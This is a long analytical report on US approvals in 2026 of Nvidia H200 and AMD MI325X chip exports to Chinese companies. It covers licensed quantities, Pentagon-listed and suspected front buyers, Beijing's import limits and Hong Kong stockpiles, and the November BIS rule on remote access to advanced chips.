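EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) gives quantities for some of the companies. The four AMD approvals it lists were for 75,000 chips each, or 300,000 in all, which leaves 579,868 for Nvidia.

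| Recipient | Nvidia H200 | AMD MI325X |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tencent and a subsidiary | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| ByteDance and a subsidiary | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | 0 |
| DiDi | 0 | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou | 0 | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 0 |
| BYD | 4,000 | 0 |
| Recipients not named in the coverage | 307,868 | 0 |
| Total | 579,868 | 300,000 |

More than half of the H200s were therefore for companies that the coverage does not name. Some of those chips were probably for JD.com, which press reports in May listed among the approved buyers.

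Baidu and BYD had licenses by May 11 but became widely known as approved buyers only in November. Some of the apparent growth from ten approved companies to two dozen may therefore have come from better reporting, not new approvals. BYD's 4,000 chips are far fewer than the tens of thousands reported in November. BIS may have approved more for BYD after May, or the November figure may have been wrong.

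Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, defended BIS. Rasgon told CNBC that there were "not that many" approvals and that BIS seemed to have approved about one in four, so it was not approving everything "willy nilly", according to Inquisitr.

The arithmetic is right, since BIS approved 25.5 percent of the chips, but that figure doesn't show what share of buyers or applications it approved. BIS could have approved nearly every buyer for fewer chips than the exporter requested. This seems to have happened with Tencent. J News Network reported that Nvidia applied on December 19, 2025, to send Tencent 445,000 H200s. By May 2026, BIS had approved 75,000.

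Seven of the nine approvals in the EconoTimes article were for 75,000 chips. Seven companies are unlikely to have needed exactly the same number, so BIS was probably applying a ceiling. Tencent and ByteDance each reached 150,000 because each had a subsidiary with a separate approval for AMD chips. The approved total is also close to what the think tank CNAS had estimated the January rule would allow, which was the computing power of nearly 900,000 H200s. The low approval rate may therefore reflect limits on volume more than doubts about particular buyers.

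BIS may not have refused all of the 2.56 million chips it had not approved. Some applications may still have been pending on May 11, and BIS can also return an application without deciding on it.

In early December, some outlets reported that the administration had cleared 580,000 Nvidia chips for China, but these were the same chips reported in November. The Washington Post had already reported "almost 580,000" on November 20, according to Political Wire's *Officials Approved Sale of 580,000 Nvidia Chips to China* (2026). *Trump administration cleared 580,000 Nvidia AI chips for China*, a blog post by Mark (2026), repeated the November figures of 579,868 H200s and 300,000 AMD chips. It also said that the Pentagon had flagged two of the buyers, whereas the committee had named four.

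### The share for companies on the Pentagon list

Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD are the four recipients named in the coverage that are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. BIS approved 75,000 chips for Alibaba, 150,000 for Tencent and its subsidiary, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for BYD. Together that is 272,000 chips, or 30.9 percent of the total approved. Their share of H200s alone was 34 percent. Both percentages are minimums, because some recipients the coverage did not name may also be on the list.

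Chris McGuire, a former US official who works on technology competition with China, called it "astonishing" that over 30 percent of the chips "sent to China" had gone to such companies. He added that this raised doubts about whether Commerce had done "any serious national security review", according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026).

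The percentage in McGuire's statement is right, but the records do not show that anyone sent the chips. BIS marked the entries "Approved, not shipped". Few licensed H200s had reached China even by July, and the mix of companies that later received them could be quite different from the one BIS approved. McGuire's factual error barely weakens the criticism of Commerce, because a security review is supposed to happen before approval, and a poor one would be a failure even if the chips never shipped.

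A bigger problem for the criticism is that, as Bloomberg Law reported, some of the companies joined the Pentagon list only after BIS had approved their chips. The Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu in June 2026, and both appear in BIS tables from May. Tencent had been on the list since January 2025. Excluding Alibaba and Baidu lowers the share approved for companies already listed from 30.9 percent to about 17 percent, whether or not BYD was on the list at the time.

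BIS cannot be blamed for ignoring Alibaba's and Baidu's place on the Pentagon's list, because they had not yet been added when it reviewed the licenses. But the Pentagon takes time to decide that a company belongs on the list, and the Defense Department is one of the agencies that review export licenses. Its officials may have known in the spring that the two companies were likely to be added. The review would be better judged by whether they told BIS, and whether BIS took it into account, than by the list as it stood in November.

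McGuire's argument is strongest for Tencent. BIS approved 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiary after another department publicly labeled Tencent a Chinese military company. The label did not make the approvals unlawful, but BIS has not publicly explained why it was satisfied that Tencent was not a military end user.

None of this has much to do with fronts, since BIS knew whom it was dealing with when it approved Tencent and Alibaba.

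### New Matrix, Maginfra and the "possible chip-smuggling fronts"

The committee's press release refers to "requests by NVIDIA to depend on possible chip-smuggling fronts" for its sales to Chinese companies. The summary identifies these possible fronts as Maginfra, New Matrix and Aivres, the California affiliate of the blacklisted server maker Inspur. J News Network reported that all three appeared on multiple Nvidia applications.

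The committee's phrase adds little evidence that any of the companies is a front. According to J News Network, the committee based its concern on public reports about the risk that the companies would divert chips. Those reports presumably include the Times's own, so the committee was mostly repeating the suspicion, not confirming it. A congressional committee's description is also not a finding by BIS or a court.

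Mast went further than the summary, saying of Maginfra and New Matrix, "Both are fake companies." Maginfra was reportedly importing servers on a large scale, so the description fits it poorly, and it is unproven for New Matrix.

The records also show that Nvidia had put these companies forward repeatedly. The repetition makes a clerical error less likely and suggests that Nvidia, or the Chinese customers whose orders it was describing, planned to rely on them. Aivres is perhaps the most surprising of the three, because Senator Tom Cotton had warned the Commerce Department about chips moving through an Inspur subsidiary two months before Nvidia's December application for Tencent. But the department had not put Aivres itself on the Entity List, so Nvidia could name it without contradicting its certifications.

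Mark describes Maginfra and New Matrix as companies that could install the chips in Chinese data centers, which fits the Times's account of them as server assemblers. In July, however, Hindustan Times' *ZTE among Chinese firms licensed to purchase Nvidia's H200 chips, documents show* (2026) listed Maginfra among the companies permitted to buy H200s. The two accounts are compatible if Maginfra was going to buy the chips, build them into servers and sell the servers.

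This role could also explain why nobody has reported a quantity for either company. If Nvidia named Maginfra as the assembler for chips ordered by an internet company, for example, BIS would probably count those chips under the internet company. Maginfra would then have no separate total, and adding one would count the same chips twice. The published figures do not show whether BIS handled the applications this way.

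It is also unclear whether BIS approved, refused or returned the applications that the committee highlighted. The press release refers only to "requests", and Mast said it would be of "tremendous concern" if BIS had approved sales to these companies. His conditional wording is odd, because the Times had reported twelve days earlier that BIS had cleared both companies. If the tables list only the final customers, Mast may not have been able to tell from them whether BIS had cleared an assembler.

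The evidence that Maginfra was approved is fairly good, because the July report was based on documents and the Times reached the same conclusion in November. The evidence that New Matrix was approved comes mainly from the Times report, which BIS has not disputed in any of its published replies.

Zhejiang Yindun Cloud Technology and Shanghai Jiatang, the two approved companies with reported ownership ties to military suppliers, do not appear in coverage of the release. They could be among the unnamed recipients of the 307,868 H200s, or BIS could have approved them after May 11. The release therefore neither supports nor weakens the Times's reporting on them.

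The committee also found that Nvidia and AMD had rated the risk of diversion as "low" in every application. Most may well have deserved that rating. But if Nvidia gave it to every application, including those naming New Matrix and Aivres, the rating could not help BIS tell risky deals from safe ones, and BIS would have had to find the risky ones itself.

Nvidia stood to benefit from a low rating. Mark, citing Reuters, wrote that Tim Teter, the Nvidia general counsel who oversaw customer checks, was also involved in obtaining the H200 licenses.

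### The replies from Nvidia, AMD and Commerce

Rizzo, Nvidia's spokesman, told CNBC that the review had taken "more than half a year" and that the approvals came with strict conditions and limited volumes. He also repeated that Nvidia had stopped shipping H200s to China. The company separately told the Washington Examiner that the shipments it had made were legal and that BIS had authorized them.

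The records do not fit well with Rizzo's timeline. Trump announced the H200 sales on December 8, 2025, and BIS had approved all 579,868 H200s in the tables by May 11, just over five months later. Rizzo may have been counting from Nvidia's earlier talks with the government, or including licenses that BIS granted after May. Individual reviews must have been shorter than five months. If BIS granted few approvals before February 25, when Nvidia made the first one public, it approved most of the chips in about eleven weeks. The reviews could still have been careful, but their length is weak evidence that they were.

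Volume limits reduce the harm a bad buyer could do but do not help identify one. Nvidia did not explain in these statements why it named Maginfra, New Matrix or Aivres. Maginfra and New Matrix did not reply to CNBC's requests for comment.

AMD said it complies with US export control laws and maintains "rigorous processes" to do so. It had attracted much less attention than Nvidia in the November coverage, although it accounted for about a third of the approved chips. The committee's warning about possible fronts concerned only Nvidia's applications.

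The Commerce Department defended its decisions by pointing to the January rule, which it said imposes "significant additional national security-related requirements" on applicants who want case-by-case review. The rule does impose them, but the statement does not address whether anyone checked the information about New Matrix.

A BIS spokesperson also told CNBC that several agencies consult on licensing decisions, but Meeks said that BIS "seemed to approve licenses for advanced chips to China with little scrutiny".

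BIS replied that Congress had received information on denials as well as approvals. But coverage of the release doesn't list the refused buyers or give reasons for the refusals, so outsiders still cannot tell whether BIS ever denied a company a license because of its owners or address.

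## How did Chinese companies and the Chinese government respond?

Neither New Matrix nor Maginfra answered reporters' questions. Chinese officials took questions about Nvidia almost daily in mid-November, but they discussed the spying allegations and American chip controls rather than whether the approved companies were genuine. Beijing's import policy had more practical effect than its spokespeople's statements, because it kept most of the licensed H200s out of the mainland. About 600,000 of the chips reportedly accumulated in Hong Kong, though that number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales.

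### The companies

It is unclear whether Inspur, Wise Road, Yindun or Jiatang made any statement.

If New Matrix is a real business, it could easily have answered the most damaging finding by saying where its factory is. But its silence is only weak evidence that it had something to hide. Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent, which nobody doubts are real companies, also did not answer Reuters' questions about H200s in the week of the Times report, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Chinese firms need their government's permission to import the chips, and the government wants them to buy Chinese ones, so they have little to gain from discussing American chips in public.

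The best-known buyers are accused instead of being military companies. Tencent called its place on the Pentagon list "clearly a mistake" in January 2025 and said it was not a military company or supplier. When the Pentagon added Alibaba and BYD in June 2026, China's foreign ministry urged the United States to stop suppressing Chinese companies and promised to defend their rights, according to a headline on the Chinese business news site 每经网. These denials bear on whether the companies are military end users but don't address who is behind New Matrix.

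### What Chinese officials said

On November 9, two days after the Times report, a reporter from the news agency AFP asked Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, about the Nvidia chips in Hong Kong. Guo replied that China's position on American chip exports was consistent and suggested asking the "competent authorities" (孟, 2026, *外媒称60万块英伟达高级芯片即将被送往中国大陆，外交部回应*). Two of the most likely authorities, the industry ministry and the National Development and Reform Commission, had not answered earlier questions from Reuters.

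Guo also called talk of a "Chinese spy" a groundless smear. When another reporter asked whether the ministry was denying that Alice Huang worked for Chinese intelligence, he repeated his statement.

He gave much the same answers over the next two days. On November 10 he did not say whether Huang was a Chinese citizen or where she was. On November 11, asked about American lawmakers who wanted tighter chip limits, he again said that China's position was consistent. His colleague Mao Ning said on November 12, according to 孟, that she was not aware of reports that Huang was in Beijing.

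The phrase "consistent position" let the ministry avoid either welcoming or rejecting the H200. Welcoming the chip would have been awkward while other officials were restricting it, as would rejecting it while Chinese companies were asking for more.

Mao was more combative about the spying allegations. According to 每经网, she said China's technological progress came from its own innovation and open cooperation, and that the United States should stop inventing spy stories to justify a technology blockade.

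The same day, a reporter asked Mao about Northwestern Polytechnical University, which had reportedly bought several H200s despite US controls. The university does defense research and is on the Entity List, so this question was closer to the November 7 report's concerns than the questions about Huang were. Mao said she was not aware of the case. She also objected to "discriminatory lists" and the suppression of Chinese institutions, according to Global Times' *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions* (2026).

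China's commerce ministry made the only explicit threat among these statements. On November 17 it said it would take countermeasures if the United States persisted with its new limits on remote access to advanced chips, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The ministry also accused Washington of interfering in trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries, and of departing from what Trump and Xi had agreed.

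The Chinese government responded much more mildly to Nvidia's halt in H200 shipments. On November 18, Guo said only that China had stated its position many times, according to 第一财经's *英伟达停止向中国供应H200芯片，外交部回应* (2026). Beijing may have cared more about the computing power its companies were already renting abroad than about chips it was keeping out of China. Another possible reason is that the halt was a company's decision, and governments rarely threaten countermeasures against such decisions.

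Both statements came around the time of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) leaders' meeting. China had scheduled it for November 18 and 19 in Shenzhen, according to Xinhua's *2026 APEC meeting to be held on Nov. 18-19 in China's Shenzhen* (2025). Reporters asked Guo whether the Huang affair would disrupt Trump's meeting with Xi there, and whether Chinese leaders planned to raise it. He said only that the two governments were in contact about their leaders' plans.

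It is unclear whether Trump and Xi discussed chip licensing in Shenzhen. In a story carried by AsiaOne, Reuters reported from the city on the first day of the summit that Nvidia's halt raised doubts about a licensing deal "negotiated by Washington and Beijing". The story did not mention any discussion of the deal between the two leaders.

### Why Beijing held back the H200

If Beijing did negotiate the deal, it never committed to taking many chips. Chinese customs blocked the H200 in mid-January 2026. Later that month, the government approved more than 400,000 for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, according to *China approves import of high-end Nvidia AI chips*, a summary of a Reuters report, but none had arrived by May. According to The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms*, Beijing had told technology companies to pause their orders, while the State Council, China's cabinet,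 pushed a supply-chain security review meant to reduce dependence on American chips.

Quartz reported in January that Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million H200s for delivery in 2026, and that Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock. Chinese chips could not yet match the H200, particularly for training AI models with Nvidia's software. But each H200 that a Chinese company buys is potentially a lost sale for a Chinese chipmaker, and the US government could cut off the supply again.

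As a compromise, officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek in July that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training, but should give priority to Chinese processors for inference (running finished models). Liu reported in *China Plans to Let Top AI Firms Buy Limited Amount of Nvidia* that the approvals were meant to offset a shortage caused by soaring demand.

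The split between training and inference lets Beijing admit American chips for training, where Chinese ones are weakest. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to work together for weeks, so slow chips or unreliable software can hold up the whole job. Inference is easier to divide into separate tasks, and a company can often make up for slower chips by using more of them. Chinese chipmakers therefore keep a large home market in inference while they try to catch up.

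Chips that Beijing would not admit to the mainland went to Hong Kong. The city is a separate customs territory, so chips can arrive there without entering the mainland, although US export rules treat it as part of China and require a license. When deliveries began in August, most of each company's licensed allowance had to stay outside the mainland.

Hong Kong does not have enough electricity for the chips to be much use there, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. A server with eight H200s can draw about 10 kilowatts, so 600,000 chips would need roughly 750 megawatts before cooling, about the output of a large power station unit.

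Shortages have pushed up prices in mainland China. By the end of October, a seller was offering an eight-chip H200 server for more than 6 million yuan, about three times the price a year earlier, AsiaOne reported. Small quantities were arriving through intermediaries and indirect routes. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are weaker but comply with US export rules. The combined list price of those orders was more than $35 billion.

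Beijing's limits made it harder for a company like New Matrix to bring in large numbers of H200s, whatever its license allowed, but they also increased the incentive for the diversion that worried American critics by making each chip on the mainland more valuable. A university procurement result from October 21 listed two H200s at 437,350 yuan each, or roughly $65,000, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment as China Has Yet to Approve* (2026). In December 2025, Reuters had reported that Nvidia planned to charge Chinese customers about $27,000 per chip. An assembler that paid Nvidia's price could more than double its money by selling to an unauthorized buyer. Every company handling the chips has this incentive, so it is not evidence against any one of them.

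### Do the numbers fit together?

The main figures for the H200 come from different sources and dates:

| Measure | Number of H200s |
| --- | --- |
| Chinese orders for delivery in 2026, as of January | More than 2 million |
| US approvals by May 11 | 579,868 |
| Total that Beijing might admit, as of July | Possibly fewer than 200,000 |
| In Hong Kong in early November | About 600,000 |
| Obtained by each of several large internet companies | About 10,000 |
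| Implied by Nvidia's $2.4 billion in licensed China sales | About 37,000 to 89,000 |

The Hong Kong total is barely plausible given US approvals. For it to be right, nearly every H200 that BIS had approved by May would have to be in the city, and BIS would have to have approved more since then to cover the chips that reached the mainland. BIS may have done so, since in August James put each company's allowance at up to 100,000 chips, more than the 75,000 that appears repeatedly in the May records.

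In mid-July, Kessler said that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong combined, according to Quaggin, so almost all of the 600,000 chips would also have had to arrive in less than four months. Nvidia had enough chips in stock in January to make this possible, if it had kept them for China.

Nvidia's sales are much harder to reconcile with the stockpile. At $27,000 per chip, the $2.4 billion Nvidia reported for the quarter that ended on October 25 would represent about 89,000 H200s. At the university's price, the total would be about 37,000, but that price probably includes a reseller's markup, so the higher estimate is better. Both estimates assume that all the licensed Hopper products Nvidia sold were H200s.

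Those sales fit the reported mainland deliveries fairly well. If "several" internet companies means three to six, they received 30,000 to 60,000 chips in total. At most a few tens of thousands of the chips sold that quarter could then have gone to Hong Kong. Selling 600,000 H200s at $27,000 each would have brought Nvidia about $16 billion.

One possible explanation is that Nvidia had moved most of the chips to Hong Kong without selling them. A company normally records a sale when the customer takes control of the goods, not when they leave the warehouse. But the 25 percent tariff on 600,000 chips would come to about $4 billion, a lot to pay for chips that Beijing might never let in.

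Nvidia could also have sold many of the chips after October 25, in which case they would appear in its next results. Its forecast of no data-center sales to China for that quarter does not rule this out. *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (Stan, 2026) reported that in August Nvidia had shipped its first H200s to China and still forecast no such revenue. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion worth. It may also have sold the chips to server makers based elsewhere and not counted those as sales to China.

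The stockpile may be smaller than reported. The 600,000 figure came from two unnamed people and is close to the number of H200s that BIS had approved by May. Someone may have counted chips as already in storage when Chinese companies had only reserved them or received permission to buy them.

The best estimate is that tens of thousands of licensed H200s had reached the mainland by early November, far fewer than Washington had approved and probably fewer than Beijing was willing to let in. The size of the Hong Kong stockpile is much less certain. The city's government did not respond to a Reuters request for comment.

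## Did licensing policy change?

In November 2026, BIS tightened its rules on data centers outside China but did not change its policy on selling H200s to Chinese companies. The new rule took effect on November 19 and limits how much computing power Chinese companies can rent abroad. It would have hindered a business like Megaspeed but would not have stopped BIS from approving New Matrix. A news search in December found no report that BIS had revoked or suspended any H200 license. BIS added Megaspeed to the Entity List on November 23, but there is no sign that it added New Matrix or Maginfra.

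### What the November rule requires

Until November, a Chinese company that could not import Nvidia's chips could rent them in another country. BIS concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that its export rules did not cover providing computing power over a network, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In May, BIS confirmed that the rules did cover chips sent to a Chinese company's subsidiaries abroad, according to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026). But a Singaporean company could buy the same chips without a license and rent them to a Chinese customer.

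The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule announced on November 16, closes much of this gap. A seller now needs a license to send advanced AI chips to a data center if the seller has "knowledge" that the data center will provide a significant amount of computing power to certain companies. These are companies headquartered, or whose ultimate parents are headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. There are 22 such countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026). In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly likely, so a seller cannot avoid the requirement by not asking whom the data center serves.

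BIS set the threshold for "significant" at a total processing performance of 12 million. An H200 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them, or 95 eight-chip servers, would reach the threshold. About 330 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips would be enough. A single BIS approval to ship 75,000 H200s to China itself, the usual amount in the May records, covers about 100 times as much computing power as the threshold.

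Spreading a Chinese customer's work over several sites may not keep a data center company under the threshold. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS counts "linked data centers" together if they share resources and balance workloads as one system. The rule also applies if a data center takes on Chinese customers after buying the chips, so the owner or operator may need a license even if it had no part in the original export. BIS also ruled out the usual allowance for foreign-made products with a small share of American parts.

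The rule applies to exports and transfers abroad, so it does not appear to cover a Chinese company that rents chips in the United States.

BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", the software that online retailers and social media companies use to choose what to show each user, because it reasoned that they do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption could be valuable to companies like Alibaba and ByteDance, but it will be hard to police. The same chips can run a recommender system one week and train a language model the next, so data center operators would have to know what their customers were doing with the chips as well as how many they were renting.

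A separate part of the rule requires a license for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whether or not the buyer has Chinese customers. BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal in those countries. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the seller meets reporting requirements. But the exemption applies only to the license requirement for those five countries, so an American cloud company in Malaysia would still need a license for chips that it planned to rent in large numbers to Chinese customers.

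The rule does not ban any of this business, and BIS will judge applications for data centers with Chinese customers case by case. A Chinese company that wants to put H200s in its own data center in Malaysia faces a presumption of denial, but a foreign company that wants to rent it the same chips there gets a case-by-case review. How strict the rule is will therefore depend on how carefully BIS examines applications, which the November 7 report had called into question.

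### When the rule took effect

The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule took effect on November 19, the day it was published in the Federal Register, as Morrison Foerster and Wiley both confirm. Inquisitr wrongly reported that the rule "takes effect in 90 days".

The mistake probably comes from a clause about existing businesses. A data center that was providing significant computing power to Chinese companies before November 19 has 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license to continue, or it will "face future export restrictions". New shipments have needed licenses since November 19, apart from a 30-day allowance for some goods already in transit.

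Data centers have to obtain the license by February, not just apply for it. The H200 reviews could take months, and if these reviews are as slow, some data centers will miss the deadline through no fault of their own. Otherwise, BIS will have to hurry, as Kessler had reportedly pressed staff to do with the H200.

BIS issued the rule as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public comments on it. Comments are due by January 19, 2027, and BIS could then revise the threshold or the exemptions.

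The rule may also lead to disputes over whether earlier conduct was legal. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS made "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centers that served Chinese companies remotely. A company accused of breaking the old rules could cite the 2009 and 2014 opinions in its defense.

### Was the rule a response to the November 7 report?

Officials had been arguing about remote access long before the Times visited New Matrix. *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) cited sources who said Trump had approved action three times and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had stalled it. Lutnick was worried about increasing trade tensions with China, according to Axios reporting relayed by Inquisitr.

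The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies rarely announce that other departments wrote their rules, and Politico took the wording as a sign that the process had bypassed Lutnick.

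The scandal over Jensen Huang and Megaspeed probably explains the timing of the rule, which came out four days after Huang resigned. The November 7 report may have added to the pressure on Commerce. But if officials had been responding mainly to that report, they would probably have addressed server assemblers in China or how BIS verifies what applicants tell it.

### How the rules would apply to a company like New Matrix

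Suppose Nvidia applied to send H200s to a server assembler with New Matrix's profile. The company is in Beijing and 17 months old, and its main owners also appear in the records of businesses linked to a firm on the Entity List. The two rules would apply as follows:

| Step | January rule | November rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the sale need a license? | Yes, like every H200 sale to China | No practical change |
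| Does the chip qualify for case-by-case review? | Yes, BIS named the H200 as an example | No change |
| Is the company too new? | No minimum age | No minimum age |
| Is a party on the Entity List? | Not on paper, so Nvidia can certify this | No change |
| Does the recipient have a secure site? | Nvidia must describe it, but nobody has to visit | No change |
| Who owns the company? | BIS can ask, and can refuse because of the answer | Sellers must look for Chinese owners, which a Beijing company would normally have |
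| Should BIS grant the license? | BIS decides on the merits | BIS decides on the merits |

The law firm Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities* (2026) calls the January requirements strict, but a company like New Matrix could meet most of them on paper. The site requirement is the most likely to cause it trouble. According to the Federal Register summary of the January rule, the exporter must certify that the recipient "has demonstrated sufficient security procedures". A company with only an unfinished room has no such procedures to demonstrate. It would have to name another site or give false information, and an inspector could check either by visiting.

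Even this requirement might not reach the assembler's premises if the application named an internet company as the ultimate consignee.

The ownership links would not automatically block the license either. The suspended Affiliates Rule would have changed that only if listed parties owned at least half of the assembler. If the owners were secretly acting for the listed firm, the certification could be false, but someone would first have to discover the arrangement.

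BIS's own review is therefore the only step at which New Matrix's age, address and owners could together lead to a refusal. The January rule let BIS refuse the company but did not require officials to gather the information that would have given them a reason to.

The November rule would add little. It newly requires sellers to check whether people in China or the other embargoed countries directly or indirectly own or control a customer, in order to find Chinese owners behind companies that appear to be from somewhere else. New Matrix is openly Chinese, and the concern is which Chinese interests might be behind it. The ownership test does not distinguish a software engineer in Beijing from a partner of a blacklisted investment firm.

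The rule could still matter after the assembler had sold its servers. BIS wrote that the rule covers data centers "wherever located", so on its face it could apply to one in China that rented out more than about 760 H200s. But those chips already needed a license, and BIS would also judge the second question case by case.

The result would be different if the same owners set up their company in Singapore. Before November, the company could have bought chips without a license if it was not a subsidiary of a Chinese company and kept the chips out of China. Now it would need a license simply because it was in Singapore, and the seller would have to look into its owners. The rule would therefore have given BIS a chance to examine Megaspeed's purchases before the chips shipped.

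### What happened to the existing approvals

Nothing in BIS's summary of the November rule cancels or suspends the H200 licenses that BIS had already granted. The December search for revoked or suspended licenses found none, but this is fairly weak evidence that there were none, because BIS can revoke a license privately. It is also unclear whether BIS reopened any of the files.

Export licenses normally last four years, so a license that BIS granted in the spring of 2026 could remain in force until 2030 unless BIS set an earlier expiration date. Nvidia's decision to stop shipping and Beijing's import limits were keeping most of the chips out of China, but Nvidia could resume shipping or Beijing could lift its limits without any new decision by BIS.

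The halt in shipments would have been a good time to re-examine New Matrix and Maginfra. BIS could have suspended both licenses until it confirmed the companies were genuine, without delaying any customer's servers. Perhaps BIS did this quietly. If it did not, the two companies could start receiving chips as soon as Nvidia and Beijing allowed it.

The absence of reports is stronger evidence about the Entity List, because BIS must publish additions in the Federal Register. News searches on December 6 found no listing of New Matrix, and coverage of Maginfra does not mention one. The public evidence against New Matrix may be too weak to justify a listing yet, although the case for listing Maginfra looks stronger.

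Megaspeed's listing may also restrict less than it seems to. Inquisitr noted that the company has subsidiaries in Malaysia. While the Affiliates Rule is suspended, BIS would have to list each one separately. The new license requirement for Malaysia partly makes up for this, since the subsidiaries would need permission to buy advanced chips anyway.

BIS does not appear to have amended the January policy. The November rule changed Part 742 of the export regulations, as the January rule had, but the change BIS describes there adds license requirements for the five countries. The policy of judging H200 sales to China case by case was still in place in early December, as were the certifications that let BIS rely on Nvidia's account of the buyer.

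### How BIS could check buyers better

The simplest improvement would be to visit the recipient before BIS approves a license. BIS expected the January rule to add about 100 applications a year. That would mean roughly two visits a week if every application named a different site, and fewer in practice because many name the same companies. An inspector would probably have noticed within minutes that New Matrix's building had no lights, but a rented factory and a few borrowed machines can fool an inspector.

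The main difficulty is that the Chinese commerce ministry could delay or refuse a visit. BIS has more leverage before it grants a license than afterward, because it can decline to approve a site it has not seen. In October 2022 it adopted a policy of penalizing companies whose governments blocked checks for too long, first by putting them on the Unverified List and then on the Entity List. But using that policy against buyers Trump had told Xi he would supply could cause a diplomatic dispute.

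BIS could instead require the exporter to hire an independent inspector, as it already does for testing the chip. That would save the government money and staff time. A visit would cost a few thousand dollars, which is trivial next to an order worth hundreds of millions. But the work might be dangerous for the inspectors. In 2023, Chinese authorities raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American firm that investigates companies for clients, and detained five employees. An inspector paid by Nvidia would also have a financial reason to clear Nvidia's customers.

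Ownership checks would cost less, because BIS could do much of the work from Washington. It could require every company that buys or handles H200s to name its owners, its sources of money and any other businesses its owners share with listed firms. BIS would still miss people who hold shares for someone else under a private agreement. But a false answer would give it clear grounds to revoke the license, which is harder to do if it never asked.

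Bringing back the Affiliates Rule would be a much broader step. The Bureau of Industry and Security noted in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) that it can make such changes without first asking for public comment. But the rule applies to ordinary goods as well as AI chips, so exporters would have to trace the owners of many customers. Beijing could also treat the rule's return as a breach of the trade truce and retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that many American manufacturers need. A disclosure requirement for H200 buyers alone would avoid most of these problems and would do more about a company like New Matrix, whose known owners are not on the list.

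Publishing the names of approved companies would let outsiders help vet them. Once reporters had New Matrix's name, they needed only a visit and some corporate records to raise doubts about it. Think tanks, competitors and Chinese-speaking researchers could check the other approved companies the same way.

There are fair objections to publication. Companies don't want rivals to know what they are buying, and Chinese buyers may not want their own government to know how much they depend on American chips. Smugglers could also use the list to find companies worth approaching. BIS could reduce these problems by publishing each company's name, address and role, but not its customers or how many chips are involved. The commerce secretary could authorize this under the existing confidentiality law. A more private alternative is to show applications to congressional committees before approval, as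 pending legislation would require.

Location verification would help after the chips had shipped, but it would be a poor substitute for checking the buyer. If a server meant for Tencent appeared at a university that does defense research, an inspector would know where to look.

Beijing might also refuse chips that report their location. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, after American lawmakers proposed requiring tracking in advanced chips. Nvidia denied that the chip contained a back door. A Chinese refusal would matter little to those who want fewer American chips in China, but it would defeat the purpose of the policy for the administration, which argued that licensed sales would keep Chinese companies from turning to Huawei.

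The same argument applies to any check that makes buying an H200 slower or more intrusive. But delay was a weak objection in 2026, because Chinese buyers were already waiting months for their own government's permission, and BIS could have used part of that time to visit two dozen companies.

Staffing is a more serious constraint. Because of the November rule, BIS will receive applications from data centers in many countries, and data centers that already have Chinese customers need answers by February. If the same officials handle these and the H200 applications, they could have less time for each buyer than they had when they approved New Matrix. BIS could concentrate on the riskiest applications, starting with those from new companies, assemblers and anyone whose owners have ties to a listed firm.
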